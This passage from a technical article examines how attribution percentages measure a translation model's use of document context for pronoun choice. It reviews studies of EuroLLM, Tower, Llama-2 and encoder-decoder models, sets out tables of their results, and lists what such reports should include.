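| Use absolute values | 3 ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) | 50% |
| Keep the raw scores | 3 ÷ (3 − 2 + 1) | 150% |

Raw scores can also add up to zero, in which case the percentage is undefined. If an antecedent has several tokens, the result depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after summing the tokens' scores.

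The treatment of signs matters especially when models often get the pronoun wrong. Suppose a model reads the antecedent but treats a masculine noun as feminine. The antecedent then counts against "er" and gets a negative score. Dropping negative scores makes its share zero, so the model seems to ignore it, while taking absolute values makes its share large, so the model seems to use it well. The percentages that Mohammed and Niculae plot could have come from any of the three treatments, so they are comparable with another study's only if both studies treated signs the same way.

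### What the two methods found

The context as a whole received between about a fifth and just under half of the attribution, and the antecedent received a few percent. EuroLLM and TowerInstruct, the two best translators of the five, gave the antecedent the smallest shares under both methods, even though TowerInstruct gave the whole context the largest share. Mohammed and Niculae conclude that translation models need explicit training to focus on the relevant parts of the context. They also write that there were no striking differences between the five models, so the differences behind the ranking are small.

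### What happened when the context changed

In the behavioural tests, the models translated each sentence with no context, with the correct context, and with a context in which the antecedent's gender was swapped. The table gives the percentage of French translations with the right pronoun in the expected place. The last row shows a much smaller encoder-decoder model that Mohammed and Niculae themselves trained on documents.

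| Model | No context | Gender swapped | Correct context | Loss from swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-9B-Instruct | 34.2 | 25.4 | 36.7 | 11.3 |
| TowerInstruct 7B | 35.9 | 29.3 | 39.5 | 10.2 |
| TowerBase 7B | 14.7 | 26.7 | 36.3 | 9.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 12.9 | 24.8 | 34.0 | 9.2 |
| ALMA 7B | 14.7 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 7.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | 51.7 | 57.7 | 65.0 | 7.3 |

In French, EuroLLM and TowerInstruct lost more accuracy than the other three language models when the antecedent's gender changed. If they had ignored the antecedent, the change should have made little difference. TowerInstruct also chose the right French pronoun more often than the other four models, despite its small antecedent share. In German, the two models with the smallest shares had the smallest and largest losses, 3.6 points for TowerInstruct and 7.8 for EuroLLM.

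In the table, correct context improved EuroLLM and TowerInstruct by only 2.5 and 3.6 points over no context, compared with 15 to 22 points for the other three models. This difference seems to support the attribution result, but the other three also gained 8 to 12 points from context with the wrong gender. Most likely, any context helps those three by showing what a translation should look like, which EuroLLM and TowerInstruct had already learned from instruction tuning.

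Perturbing the context hardly changed overall translation quality. On a set of translated TED talks, it lowered TowerInstruct's German score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 58.1 to 57.7, and EuroLLM's from 60.4 to 59.1. TowerBase was an exception in French, where its score fell from 58.9 to 44.2. We would expect small effects on overall quality even from a model that uses context well, because few words depend on it. Mohammed and Niculae (2024) tagged German TED talks for an earlier study, *On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems*, and found that only 0.4% of the words were pronouns whose translation depended on context.

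### Does a small share mean poor use of context?

The behavioural results support the claim that these language models handle pronouns poorly. Even with the correct context, all five models got less than 50% of French pronouns right, the rate Mohammed and Niculae give for random guessing, although their measure doesn't count correct pronouns that appear in unexpected places. The small encoder-decoder model did far better. The advice to train on documents therefore looks reasonable, but the attribution percentages add little support for it.

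One reason is that the percentage falls as more tokens share the total, as the hit ratio does in the password test. EuroLLM has its own tokenizer, so it splits the same text differently from the four Llama-2 models. EuroLLM and TowerInstruct are also the two instruction-tuned models compared, and any formatting tokens added to their prompts would receive part of the credit. This can't fully explain TowerInstruct's result, because extra tokens outside the context would have lowered its context share too.

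Another problem is that the antecedent's share of the correct pronoun's score can be tiny even when the antecedent alone determines which pronoun scores higher. This is because most of the surrounding text helps to predict that a pronoun comes next, whichever one it is. For example, if the antecedent adds 0.3 logits to "er" and nothing to "es", while all other tokens together add 9.7 to each, the antecedent accounts for only 3% of the score for "er" but all of its lead over "es".

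There is also no established threshold above which the antecedent's share counts as good. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems had the same problem when they studied which source words lead a translation model to choose a gender, and they describe the lack of a scoring threshold as a problem to solve first. An analyst can at least compare the antecedent's share with the share it would have if all tokens scored equally, or with the shares of other nouns in the same context.

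Using two methods makes it less likely that the ranking comes from a quirk of either one. If both had ranked the five models at random, they would have agreed on the bottom two one time in ten, but the methods were not independent. Both used the same examples, annotated antecedents and forced pronouns, and both divided by a total, so a fault in any of these could have affected both in the same way. Their agreement is evidence that the antecedent's share was smaller in EuroLLM and TowerInstruct, but not that a smaller share means worse use of the antecedent.

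### An earlier study of encoder-decoder models

In their 2024 study, Mohammed and Niculae compared three ways of giving document context to small translation models. One model had learned to translate single sentences but received five earlier sentences and their translations anyway. Another had trained on joined sentences. The third used separate encoders for the context and the current sentence. They measured attribution with ALTI+, a version of ALTI for encoder-decoder models, whose shares are never negative, so the treatment of signs wasn't an issue. These are the German results:

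| Model | Antecedent share | Context share | Pronoun accuracy | BLEU with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single sentences | 1.69% | 89.71% | 47% | 3.5 |
| Trained on joined sentences | 2.86% | 78.09% | 58% | 23.3 |
| Separate encoders | 0.07% | 2.36% | 43% | 23.7 |

Pronoun accuracy here is how often the model gave the correct translation a higher probability than one with the wrong pronoun. BLEU, computed here on TED talks, measures overlap with a reference translation. The model with the largest context share produced almost unusable translations because its training included no inputs that long. Without context, its BLEU score was 23.2.

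In French, this model even gave the antecedent the largest share, 3.57% compared with 2.59% for the model trained on joined sentences, but it was less accurate on pronouns, at 81% compared with 85%. A larger share therefore doesn't guarantee more accurate pronouns. Mohammed and Niculae recommend treating the antecedent's share and pronoun accuracy as separate measures.

In the model with separate encoders, the context received almost none of the attribution. The model's German pronoun accuracy was 43% with or without context, and its BLEU score was the same when random words replaced the context. Attribution is most convincing here because the context's share is close to zero and the behavioural results agree with it.

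The differences between the other shares are harder to interpret. ContraPro's German sentences average about 8.5 words. Five sentences in each language, plus the current sentence and part of its translation, come to roughly 97 words. If the antecedent is one word in each language, an equal division among all the words would give it about 2%. By this rough estimate, the best German model's 2.86% is only 1.4 times an equal share.

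The size of the difference between models also depends on how the context was annotated. The model trained on joined sentences gave automatically marked French antecedents ten times the share that the model with separate encoders did. For words that human translators had marked as useful, its share was only about twice as large (1.03% against 0.53%). Mohammed and Niculae consider the trends similar enough to use automatic annotation in place of human annotation. That is reasonable for ranking these two models, but not for measuring the gap between them.

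### Finding the words that depend on context

ContraPro specifies in advance which word needs context. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, developed a method, PECoRe, that looks for such words in any translation:

1. The model translates a sentence with its context. The program then feeds it the same translation without the context and compares the predicted distributions at each token. Tokens with an unusually large difference count as context-sensitive.
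2. For each of these tokens, the program finds the token the model would have preferred without context and uses it as the foil. A contrastive attribution method then identifies the context words responsible for the change.

If a model writes "elles" with context but would have written "ils" without it, PECoRe looks for the words that favoured "elles" over "ils". The model's output without context serves as the foil, so the analyst doesn't have to invent one.

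Sarti and colleagues tested several ways to carry out the first step on 650 English–French translations with annotated context-sensitive words. Comparing the full predicted distributions worked well. The context's share of the total gradient norm, which is very close to an attribution percentage, performed poorly. They conclude that the context's total share cannot reliably predict which words depend on context. They did not test shares from ALTI-Logit or erasure, but their result is a good reason not to treat a large context share as proof of reliance.

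They also separated translations that needed context from those that didn't. Their largest bilingual model, after training with context, translated 83% of the ambiguous pronouns in one dataset correctly. This included 58% that it got right only with context and 25% that it also got right without it, often because the model defaults to the masculine. An antecedent may deserve little credit for the 25%, and including them in an average lowers its share without showing how the model uses context when it needs it.

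PECoRe can also show when a model uses context badly. In one text, a crowd of market women forces a king and Madam Elizabeth to return to Paris. The next sentence refers to the two of them as "they", which should be the masculine "ils" in French, but the model wrote the feminine "elles". PECoRe traced the error to the market women. In another text, a different model relied on an earlier sentence that gave a time as 10:00 and wrote a rugby score of 26-00 as "26:00".

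The evaluation of PECoRe against human annotations measures only plausibility, and its results varied widely from one example to the next.

### Examples in the prompt

In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) studied a different kind of context, namely five translated examples placed before the sentence to be translated. They used ALTI to measure how much each part of the prompt contributed to translations by Llama-2 7B and the Tower models. They summed the token shares in each part and averaged the result over the translation.

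Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In models without training on translated text, the first example contributed most in over 95% of cases, compared with the 20% expected if order made no difference. Training on translated text reduced the contribution of the examples. A version of Tower with extra training only on text in single languages behaved much like Llama-2, so the reduction came from the translations rather than from extra training in general.

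Part of the preference for early examples may come from ALTI itself. Later positions can draw on the first example, but it can't draw on them, so multiplying the layers can move credit towards the start, as in the earlier two-token example. Zaranis and colleagues found that an instruction at the start of the prompt received little credit, which is evidence against a pure position effect. However, the instruction was one short sentence, and adding up token shares favours longer parts. When they made the last example a copy of the test sentence with its translation, the preference for the first example shrank greatly in the Tower models but remained well above chance in Llama-2. Removing or swapping the examples would show how much the translations depend on their order.

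They also checked the scores against something outside the attribution method. In one case, Tower copied the translation from the first example instead of translating the new sentence, and the new sentence contributed only a quarter as much as that example. To see whether this was typical, they tested how well a low source contribution identifies hallucinations, here translations detached from the source. Another language model labelled these. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination has a lower source contribution than a randomly chosen normal translation:

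| Model and direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Tower, German to English | 97.3% |
| Tower, English to Russian | 88.7% |
| Llama-2, English to Russian | 52.3% |

Chance is 50%, so the source contribution was an excellent warning sign for Tower and almost useless for Llama-2. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example, while Llama-2's were not. This kind of check provides the reference value that the pronoun study lacks, because it compares a share with the same model's values during normal translation. But the Llama-2 result shows that a threshold based on those values has to be tested separately for each model and type of error.

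### What to report

A reader can interpret an attribution percentage only if the report includes:

- **The output:** the word, any foil, whether the scores explain a logit or a probability, and whether the model wrote the word itself or the analyst forced it.
- **The method:** how erasure removes tokens, or which parts of the logit ALTI-Logit leaves unassigned.
- **The calculation:** the treatment of signs, the order of adding and taking absolute values, and whether the average is over examples or over all tokens together.
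- **The tokens:** which ones count as antecedent and context, who or what annotated them, and whether the total includes the instructions, the first token and the translation so far.
- **A reference value:** the number of tokens in each group, the share under equal division and, if possible, the share of comparable words that should not matter.
- **The examples:** how many there were, how much the shares varied, and separate results for correct and incorrect outputs and for cases where the model needed the context.
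- **A behavioural test:** what happened to the output when the analyst changed the relevant words.

With invented numbers, a report on the amusement park might read: "The antecedent made up 3 of 120 input tokens and received 9% of the positive ALTI-Logit scores for 'er' against 'es', compared with 2.5% if the scores were divided equally among tokens. Replacing the antecedent with a feminine noun changed the pronoun to 'sie' in 70 of 100 examples." The 70 changed pronouns are direct evidence that the model uses the antecedent, and the 9% is a measure of its prominence in this division of credit.
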